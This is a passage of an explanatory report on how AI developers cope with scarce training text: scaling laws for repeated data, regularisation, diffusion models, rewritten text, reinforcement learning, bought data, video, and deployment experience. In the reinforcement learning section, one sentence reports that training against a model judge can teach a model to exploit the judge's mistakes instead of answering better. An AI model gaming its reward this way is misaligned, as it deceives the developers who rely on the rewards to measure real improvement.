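U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and e is about 2.718. Their experiments gave an R* of about 15.4, which makes each repetition worth about 6% less than the last. For four epochs:

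D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))) ≈ 3.7 × U

Four passes through 10 trillion tokens are therefore worth about as much as one pass through 37 trillion.

| Epochs | Equivalent single pass through new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.6 × U |
| 40 | 15.2 × U |
| 100 | 16.4 × U |

Repeating a text can make it worth at most 1 + R*, or 16.4, times its size in new text. For a given model, compute grows in proportion to the number of epochs, so going from 40 epochs to 100 takes 2.5 times the compute and adds almost nothing. If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a 16.4-fold gain would cover about three years of growth.

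The formula treats model size the same way, so a model much larger than the best size for one pass through the text counts as a smaller one. The constant for parameters is only 5.3, which means extra parameters lose their value faster than extra passes, so under this law it is better to train a smaller model for more epochs. Galactica, a language model for science, has 120 billion parameters and was trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, 40 billion parameters and almost 13 epochs would have been a better use of the same compute.

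With only 100 million tokens, they cut the loss by more than half compared with the best model trained for a single pass. This took about 7,000 times as much compute, because they had to make both the model and the number of epochs 20 to 60 times larger.

Too many passes made the loss rise again because the models overfitted, meaning they memorised details of their training text that do not help with other text. The 2023 law does not account for this rise. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the law's constants. They argued that a developer can stop training before the loss starts to rise.

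### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Developers can also make overfitting less likely through regularisation, which is any change to training that discourages a model from memorising. A common form, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, increasing the model's size eventually made it worse, and the loss was higher at 1.4 billion parameters than at 600 million. The best weight decay for these large models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss would reach 3.43 for an infinitely large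 model, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained in the usual way.

Ensembles lowered the loss further. To make an ensemble, a developer trains several models separately on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of examples, and averages their predictions. This may help because each model picks up different features of the text. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17.

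Kim and colleagues express these gains as the amount of distinct text that the usual method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Largest gain they measured | Estimate for unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| One model, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble, strong weight decay | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The usual method in this comparison already repeats the text, so these gains come on top of those from repetition. If a 3.75-fold gain were possible with frontier models, text would run out about a year and a half later.

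Ensembling takes a lot more compute. The ensemble behind the measured 3.75 had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The recipe for ensembles also doubles the number of epochs, so training this one takes about ten times the compute of the single model behind the 2.09. That is roughly 11,000 times the compute the Chinchilla rule would give for 200 million tokens. Every answer also requires running all five models.

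Distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another, removes most of the compute needed to run an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight small models generate text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model had a loss of 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of its size trained without the ensemble's text. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even text from a single model could make a new model of the same size better than the one that generated it. As in the experiments on model collapse, keeping the original text in the mixture seems to have been essential.

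The paper reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency from further training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73-billion-token dataset averaged 39.2%. But the models in the ensemble were trained with smaller batches than the single model. Smaller batches alone raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so the gain from repetition and ensembles is probably well below 17.5-fold.

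### A law that includes overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the overfitted runs and tried to predict them. They trained hundreds of models with up to about a billion parameters, and made up to 16 passes through samples of 50 million to 800 million tokens. They compared each loss with what the Chinchilla formula would give if repeated tokens were as good as new ones. The shortfall was larger for more repetitions, larger models and smaller samples. Their simplest formula adds a single penalty for it:

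L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(U × (1 + R))ᵝ + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula for a model with N parameters, with repeated tokens counted in full. The last term is the loss added by overfitting, and its size depends on P, which was about 0.023 with the usual weight decay.

For a model with 500 million parameters and 500 million distinct tokens, the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens (N/U) is 1, so each repetition adds a penalty of 0.023 to the loss. The first few repetitions reduce the third term by more than that, but after seven or eight epochs another pass raises the total loss. With 2 billion parameters and the same text, the best number of epochs is about three. Under the 2023 law, another pass can stop helping but never raises the loss.

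Lovelace and colleagues tested each law by using it to choose a model and then training that model. The table gives the results for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 law | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

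The new law favours larger models and fewer epochs, the opposite of what Muennighoff and colleagues recommended in 2023. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants of the basic formula, which the 2023 paper took from DeepMind's training runs. These constants fit the paper's own single-epoch runs poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted them to those runs, the constant for extra parameters rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which meant that extra parameters hardly lost any value, and the 2023 law also favoured larger models. The two laws still differ on whether repetition can do harm, but both predict only a small penalty for a few passes when the model is small relative to its text.

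The new law also helps explain why Kim and colleagues needed so much weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. In the example with 500 million parameters, the best number of epochs rises from seven or eight to about 13. Strong weight decay raises the loss when a model trains on its text only once, but it helps when a developer has enough compute to repeat the text many times. With 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

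### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models can make many more passes over the same data than ordinary language models before they overfit. During training, a random share of the tokens in each passage is hidden, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model predicts the next token. To write new text, a masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over a number of steps. Because different tokens are hidden on each training pass, a repeated passage is harder to memorise.

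In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models on 25 million to 100 million distinct tokens, for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and was still improving. When they fitted the 2023 law to their results, R* was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. Repeated text was almost as good as new text for about 100 epochs with diffusion models, compared with about four with ordinary ones.

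Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used larger samples in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. A diffusion model with a billion parameters did about as well on 0.5 billion distinct tokens as an ordinary model did on 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on programming tests. Diffusion models still overfit when the sample was small and the training long enough.

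Diffusion models require much more compute, which is a serious drawback. Ni and colleagues estimate that these models need at least 100 times as much training compute as ordinary ones to reach their best performance. They also use between 16 and 4,700 times as much compute to write an answer, depending on its length, although chips can do much of that work in parallel.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also estimated how much compute a diffusion model needs before it overtakes an ordinary one. For 100 million tokens, their formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and each tenfold increase in text raises the requirement about 150-fold. For the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek collected for its latest model, the formula gives about 4 × 10³¹ operations, nearly a thousand times the compute of the training runs that Villalobos and colleagues expect in 2028. That figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments,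 but it suggests that diffusion would help with small collections long before it helped with the whole web.

The advantage may also come largely from a weak baseline. Both comparisons used training settings developed for ordinary models that see their data only once. Prabhudesai and colleagues, for example, used a weight decay of 0.1. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with stronger weight decay, using 100 million tokens and models with 257 million parameters.

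| Model | Loss with usual weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's clear lead disappeared. The remaining difference does not prove the ordinary model is better, because the loss computed for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss.

Researchers also disagree about why diffusion helps. Prabhudesai and colleagues credit the many orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict tokens. In their experiments, ordinary models did almost as well as diffusion models when they learned to predict each text in 16 different orders, but hiding some of their input tokens did not help. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), however, reports that combining the ordinary training objective with diffusion-style hiding of input tokens gave almost the same results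 as full diffusion, which suggests that hiding tokens is what helps.

Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token twice for each passage, once from the full text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Compared with strong weight decay alone, this lowered the loss by 0.006 for their smallest model and 0.03 for the largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. Each training step takes roughly twice the compute, but the finished model generates text in the ordinary way, with no extra compute.

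### When only one kind of text is scarce

Most of these experiments repeat all the data equally often. In practice, a developer may have plenty of English web text but little German, mathematics or carefully edited writing. Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), using more than 2,000 training runs and models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a small collection of scarce text with general text that never ran out, and measured the loss on the scarce text.

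The number of times a model sees each scarce token is

r = h × D / T

where D is the total number of training tokens, h is the share of them drawn from the scarce collection, and T is the size of that collection. A model with 539 million parameters, for example, trained on about 54 billion tokens. With 50 million German tokens, it did best on German when 1.9% of its training text was German, which means that it saw each German token about 20 times.

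In their experiments, the best number of repetitions often reached 15 to 20, far more than the four epochs that many developers treat as a limit. The general text seems to act as regularisation, because the model keeps having to predict passages it has never seen. Larger models started to overfit after fewer repetitions but still reached a lower loss, which agrees with Lovelace and colleagues' results.

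Sedova and colleagues apply the 2023 formula to the scarce text alone. Their effective amount of data is

(1 − h) × D + τ × T × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

The first part is the general text, which counts in full. In the second part, r₁ corresponds to R*, and τ sets how much a scarce token counts relative to a general one. The loss follows the usual power law, plus a small penalty that grows with h. Sedova and colleagues also tried a single formula for all tokens, as in the 2023 law, but it failed to predict the German results. Even the mixture recommended by their own formula typically wasted about a quarter of the training tokens compared with the best mixture they found by trial.

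Such heavy repetition has limits. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Danny Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Sedova and colleagues also judged their models by performance on the scarce text, so their best mixture for German may not be the best for a general model.

A developer can sometimes avoid repeating text too often by accepting slightly worse text. In another of Sedova and colleagues' experiments, the best 1% of a web collection came to 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, models using that 1% as their scarce text reached a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text (lower is better), while models using the best 10% reached 2.33. A developer can also add a different kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English training text with Python code without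 lowering its scores on language tasks.

### From small experiments to frontier models

The main uncertainty is whether any of these results hold for frontier models. The largest experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues used 178 billion distinct tokens, and researchers have tested the methods that save the most text only in much smaller experiments. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens to train models from scratch, about a twenty-thousandth of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model.

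Even the small experiments disagree about how quickly repeated text loses its value. With the usual weight decay, R* for ordinary models was about 8 in Lovelace and colleagues' runs, 15 in the 2023 paper and 31 in Prabhudesai and colleagues' runs. Unlimited repetition would therefore make a dataset worth between 9 and 32 times as much as a single pass through it. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, the difference between 9 and 32 times amounts to only about a year and a half of growth.

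The shape of the formula is also in doubt. Xu and colleagues found that large models gained more from extra text than small ones did, which the Chinchilla formula does not allow for, and proposed a formula that combines the two limits:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ)

The term with N dominates when the model is small, so extra text hardly matters, but the term with U dominates when the model is large. The constant ρ sets how sharply the formula shifts from the first term to the second. When fitted to runs with up to 300 million distinct tokens, the formula predicted the losses for runs with 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with about 0.03 for both the Chinchilla formula and the 2023 law.

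That accuracy over a small step is only weak evidence of accuracy over much larger ones. Xu and colleagues' fit puts the lowest possible loss at about 0.3, while Kim and colleagues' fits put it at about 1.9, although both groups used samples of the same web dataset. Different ways of splitting text into tokens could not explain such a large gap.

Overfitting is just as hard to extrapolate. Under Lovelace and colleagues' simplest law, the best number of epochs for a model with 750 billion parameters and 15 trillion distinct tokens is about three. Their version with four constants in the penalty fits their small runs better. Under that version, even a second epoch would raise the large model's loss, but with strong weight decay the best number of epochs would be eight or nine.

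A higher loss may not mean a less able model. Ni and colleagues trained an ordinary model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens, until its loss on held-out text was clearly rising. Its predictions had become overconfident, which greatly increases the loss. But on multiple-choice tests, the gap between the scores it gave to right and wrong answers was still widening.

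## New sources of training data

Developers who are short of text can have a model rewrite what they have instead of training repeatedly on the same wording. They can also train models on the models' own attempts at problems, work bought from human experts, images and video, or records of AI systems in use.

### Rewriting existing text

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, describes one way to rewrite training data. Moonshot prompts a language model to restate a passage in a certain style or from a certain point of view while keeping the facts. The model rewrites long documents piece by piece, using its earlier output as context so that the pieces fit together. An automatic check then compares the meaning of each new passage with that of the original. Moonshot also rewrote mathematical documents as study notes and translated some from other languages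 into English.

To compare rewriting with repetition, Moonshot trained an early version of Kimi K2 on Wikipedia-style text and asked it short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes through the original text. It answered 27.4% correctly after ten passes through a single rewritten version and 28.9% after one pass through each of ten different rewritten versions, so most of the gain came from the first rewrite. Moonshot rewrote each of its larger collections at most twice, and it lists factual errors and scaling to very large datasets among the unsolved problems.

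*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the company DatologyAI, tested whether rewriting existing text can make up for a shortage of new text. Researchers trained several billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. They trained one model only on real text, with no repeats. For the others, they removed half of that text to simulate a shortage and filled the gap in different ways.

| Training data | Average score on 14 tests |
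|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens of real text | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens of real text, repeated once | 45.5% |
| Real text plus a model's continuations of it | 46.2% |
| Real text plus BeyondWeb's varied rewrites | 50.4% |

The continuations compensated for the missing text, but some of their content may have been new because they came from Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The rewrites did better than real text. Their style probably explains part of the gain, because less than 3% of web text is conversational and many of the tests consist of questions. But raising the share of real conversational text from about 4% to 50% improved scores by only 0.9 percentage points. Packing more information into each token also helped a little. Adding plain summaries of web pages raised the average score from 45.5% to 46.7%.

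The rewriting model's knowledge seems to matter less than the source text. DatologyAI compared four rewriters with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the one with the lowest test scores produced the best training data. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it benefits from results like these. It also claims that an 8-billion-parameter model learned 7.7 times faster on the company's data than on ordinary web data. That comparison overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the rewrites started from carefully selected pages, whereas the ordinary data had little filtering.

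Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, estimated how much new text would be needed to match the benefit of rewriting existing text. They gave small models a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends, which was 4 billion tokens for a model with 2 billion parameters. Repeating those tokens until the model stopped improving worked as well as training on 21.8 billion tokens of new text. Adding rewrites raised that figure 3.4-fold, to 73.9 billion. For their smallest model, the increase was 5.2-fold. If frontier models saw gains in this range and datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, text would last one and a half to two years longer.

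Yu and Xiong did not compare their method with strong weight decay, which also helps models learn more from repeated text, so the advantage may be smaller against a better baseline. Results also varied by test. With 2 billion parameters, the model trained on rewrites scored higher on average than one trained on the same number of new tokens. It was better at answering commonsense questions, but worse at choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene (53.9% against 56.5%).

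### How much rewritten text to use

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared different proportions of rewritten text in training data, using more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training on rewritten web pages alone was no better than training on ordinary ones. But with large datasets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%. The ordinary text was unfiltered, so a good filter might have provided some of the same gain.

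In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) put the best share at 60% to 80%. The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. The first measured loss on many kinds of English text, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. They had turned web pages into tables, tutorials, worked mathematics problems and lists of questions and answers, which resemble those tests. As in Yu and Xiong's experiments, models trained on this material did worse on everyday scenes. Both studies found that a mixture works better than rewritten text alone.

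Rewriting can also rescue text that developers would otherwise throw away. Niklaus and colleagues trained a model only on high-quality pages, and it averaged 11.8 points out of 100. Replacing half of those pages with rewritten versions of low-quality pages raised the average to 13.0. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that filtering removes 60% to 90% of web text. If rewriting made all of that text usable, the stock would be 2.5 to 10 times as large. This is an upper limit, because many rejected pages contain nothing worth rewriting.

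Rewriting text is cheap because a small model can do it. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from rewriters with more than about a billion parameters, although the Meta study found that a model with 8 billion worked better than one with 3 billion. The final dataset from Niklaus and colleagues, 486 billion tokens, took about 14,700 chip-hours on high-end chips. At the same rate, 30 trillion tokens would take about 900,000 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is under $2 million, a tiny part of the cost of a frontier training run.

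Rewriting need not cause model collapse, because each passage starts from a different piece of human writing, and developers can discard bad rewrites and keep the originals in the training data. Quality control makes a large difference. When Yu and Xiong first asked a small model to turn web pages into questions and answers, only 35% of the results were faithful to the page. The share rose to 96% after they trained it with rewards for good writing, faithfulness, and content that the other model had not yet learned. Without the reward for faithfulness, their smallest model's gain over repetition fell from 5.2 times to 2.1 times.

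Rewrites can still be too uniform. When Niklaus and colleagues asked a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to write mathematics problems, 76% of 10,000 outputs opened with the same heading. Another model followed the instructions less strictly and often left solutions unfinished, but its more varied output was better training data.

Rewriting may help a model remember the facts in a text, but even perfect rewriting adds no new ones.

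### Reinforcement learning with a checker

In reinforcement learning, a model can produce new training data by trying things that no person has written down. A classic example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It started with the rules and no human games. At each move, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. AlphaZero played against itself, and training on these games taught the network to predict the moves that the search had preferred and the winner of each game.

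AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

Reasoning models learn in a similar loop, which *Agentic Large Language Models* describes as combining data generation and training. One example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer to a problem. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that a program then gives one reward if the answer is correct and another if the output has the required format. The program does not grade the reasoning. DeepSeek trained one version this way without first showing it any worked examples. That version's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

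DeepSeek's training method has the model attempt each question several times and compares the results. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so correct attempts are 0.75 above average and wrong ones are 0.25 below. The method divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.43. Training then makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and those in wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.58. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

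In reinforcement learning, the model writes every attempt itself, so the new information has to come from the checker that marks each attempt right or wrong. A verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a verdict carries about 0.01 bits on average. One attempt can run to thousands of tokens, whereas in pretraining the model receives a correction at every token. Reinforcement learning therefore needs much less human text than pretraining, but a lot of compute for each thing the model learns.

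How far this source can grow depends on the checker. For a school mathematics problem, the checker usually compares the model's answer with one a person wrote down, so each new problem takes human work. For a computer program, it runs a set of tests. In chess or formal proof, it applies fixed rules that work on any attempt, including one nobody has thought of before. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more, according to David Silver and Richard Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

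Many tasks have no such checker, which *SARL* (2026) calls a bottleneck because the method depends on objective answers and automatic checking. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even with a checker, rewards can be too rare when a subject is new to the model.

Some developers use a model to judge answers during training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) mentions General-Reasoner, which does this for questions in many subjects, and Kimi K2 learned partly by evaluating its own answers against written criteria. But these judges make mistakes, and training can teach a model to exploit those mistakes instead of giving better answers.

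### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only brings out what it learned in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any were correct.

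Given a single attempt at each problem, the models did better after reinforcement learning, but given tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models did better on all the mathematics tests. On one test, the share of problems that a model with 32 billion parameters solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher before reinforcement learning than after it.

Lucky guesses do not explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's output widened the range.

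In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) defend the opposite view. They invented four systems of algebra that no model could have seen in pretraining, trained models only on single-step calculations, and tested them on problems with two to five steps. Reinforcement learning enabled the models to solve some problems they had not solved before. Success rates on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. The models also got worse at some skills, which fits the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw.

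In Wang and colleagues' main example, a model gets each step right 30% of the time, so it solves a five-step problem in 0.24% of attempts (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate per step to 70%, it solves the problem in 17% of attempts. They count this as a new ability because the original model would usually fail 128 times in a row. But in 1,000 attempts, the original model would succeed at least once about 91% of the time, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it would already have the ability.

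The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability, and it matters less for long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, the model would almost certainly not succeed in any practical number of attempts. Solving the task after training would then count as a new ability by either definition.

Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning can create new abilities in the stricter sense. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that longer training on more varied tasks let a small model solve problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it made. AlphaZero had no pretraining on human games, so reinforcement learning can clearly build an ability from nothing when the checker is perfect and attempts are easy to generate. Yue and colleagues studied fairly short training on public problem sets, and they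 suggest that longer training and more interaction with an environment might give different results. Pretraining alone also seems unlikely to explain the mathematical results of 2026, which include proofs that nobody had written before.

Even if reinforcement learning only helped a model solve more reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally, it would still help a developer who was short of text. The developer could add the correct solutions to the next model's pretraining data, and the next round of reinforcement learning would start from a more capable model.

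### Paid experts and simulated environments

Developers now buy many of the problems and checkers they need. Will Depue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year, not counting work by their own staff. He expects the total to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would mean nearly doubling every year from 2026.

Depue gives no breakdown, but suppliers' revenues make his current figure plausible. Surge AI alone has had more than $1 billion in revenue, and Depue mentions a rumour of $2 billion for another supplier, Mercor. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on simulated environments over the following year. None of these figures supports the forecast for 2030.

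Developers pay for licences to private datasets, for difficult problems with reliable answers, and for records of experts doing their jobs. They also buy simulated environments, which are practice versions of workplace software. In an imitation online shop, for example, a model might have to find an order and refund it. A program then checks whether the right customer received the right amount. Models can also help build these environments. Moonshot used a largely automatic process to create tools, simulated users and tasks for Kimi K2, and collected verifiable examples of tool use.

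Paid writing cannot match the web in quantity. If all $7 billion went to experts who earned $100 an hour and wrote 1,000 words an hour, they would produce about 90 billion tokens a year, less than 0.3% of DeepSeek's latest pretraining dataset. Developers can get more training data for the same money by buying problems and environments. If a model attempts 100,000 problems 1,000 times each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates a trillion tokens of practice. But a problem stops being useful once the model always solves it, and Depue says developers are quickly running out of hard ones.

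Depue also argues that private data will make rival models less alike. He thinks models from different companies have been similar because the companies trained them on much the same web pages. As companies collect their own data, their models should develop different strengths. He cites OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity as early examples, and attributes both to focused data collection.

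If he is right, the newest training data increasingly differs between companies, even if the public web is becoming more uniform. But he offers no measurements, and different research priorities could also explain the two leads. Models could still become more alike if suppliers sell similar data to several developers, or if developers train on the output of one another's models.

Companies with valuable private data may not want to sell it. A commenter on Depue's essay argues that most large firms will insist that AI developers keep none of their data, because selling it would give away their advantage over competitors. The commenter suggests that models should instead learn on the job inside each company, without passing anything back to the developer.

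### Images and video

Images and video could add far more tokens than text. In a 2024 report on how long AI scaling can continue, Epoch AI estimated that images, video and audio might triple the data available for training. The number of tokens depends heavily on how a model divides up a picture. People upload roughly 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 950 billion seconds a year. Google's Gemini models have used 258 tokens per second of video, excluding audio. At that rate, a year of uploads is about 240 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the estimated 300 trillion in the stock of public text.

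Most of those tokens describe things like walls, faces and pavements that hardly change from one second to the next. Even if someone spoke at a normal pace throughout every video, a year of uploads would contain only about 3 trillion tokens of speech. That would be a useful addition, especially for languages that people speak more than they write. But it is about one-eightieth of the video total, so adding text and video tokens greatly overstates the supply for a language model.

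The evidence that other kinds of data improve language ability is mixed. In 2023, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta studied seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code, in about 250 training runs. Small models often did worse when they were trained on two kinds at once, because the two competed for limited capacity. This competition weakened as models and datasets grew. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on both speech and text did better than separate models trained on only one of them.

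In 2023, Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues tested whether training on pictures helps a model learn what words mean. Pictures helped when the model had very little text, but the benefit mostly disappeared with more text. Pictures may therefore help least with the abilities that models already learn well from text. They are useful for visual tasks, such as reading charts or controlling a robot, so developers already include them in training.

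### Experience from use in the world

Silver and Sutton argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science, because models have already absorbed most of what good human sources can teach. They expect the next large gains to come from experience, meaning data that an AI system generates by acting and observing what happens. The system's reward would depend on the results of its actions instead of a person's opinion of its answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep over many months, and a language tutor from the student's exam results.

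AI systems produce roughly 160,000 trillion tokens a year, based on Amir's figure of 5 billion a second. One per cent of that would be about five times the estimated stock of public text. Most of this output has little value for training, because the systems answer similar requests repeatedly and rarely receive feedback on whether their answers worked.

Some products get clear feedback from their users. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In September 2025, Cursor's developer said that this feature handled more than 400 million requests a day and that the company was retraining the model on users' responses. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them 28% more often. The retraining improved one narrow skill, and the higher acceptance rate shows only that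 users liked the suggestions, not that the resulting programs were better.

Silver and Sutton's essay is an argument about the future and reports no experiment in which this kind of experience improved a general language model. Training on private conversations raises the same objections as training on private messages. A system that learns by acting can also do damage while it learns. Results from the physical world arrive slowly. A model can check a thousand proofs in the time it takes to grow one batch of cells, and extra compute doesn't make the cells grow faster.

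## What happened to AI progress between 2023 and 2026

By the end of 2024, some of the best-known people in AI thought the shortage of text had already begun. That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that compute was still growing but there is only one internet, so pretraining in its familiar form would end. He expected AI to keep improving by other means, and mentioned synthetic data, AI agents and using more compute when models answer questions.

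Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, went further in January 2025, saying that AI training had used up "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024, according to TRT World. Known training sets don't support this. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Later in 2025, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, according to Transformer. Musk's claim would be easier to defend if he meant only that developers had already used the best sources.

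The idea also reached AI law scholars. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI. He wrote that there was growing evidence this approach "may be hitting a wall", and that the major companies were turning to reasoning models.

### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm these fears. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5. Running out of text could explain that decision, but so could a shortage of chips or a more efficient way to improve its models.

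OpenAI was certainly short of chips. To continue the growth in pretraining compute across earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations. By You's estimate, this would have taken at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had around 500,000. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. In You's view, tying up about half of its chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

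Text was less of an obstacle. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 58 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate allows for about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, so OpenAI could probably have found enough, though it would have needed a large share of them.

The best evidence for cheaper gains elsewhere comes from Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss reflects only pretraining, not reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives his scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5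 scores 150.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

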